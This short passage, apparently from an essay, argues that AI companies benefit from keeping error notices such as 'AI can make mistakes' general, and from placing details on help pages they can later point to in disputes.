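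A company has an incentive to keep its notice general. "AI can make mistakes" covers invented references, misreported findings and any failure the company has yet to discover. A notice that mentioned only invented references would be more useful to the parent, but it would help the company less in a dispute about a misreported finding. The company can also publish the details on a help page, as OpenAI does, and later show that it disclosed them, whether or not the parent ever saw the page.
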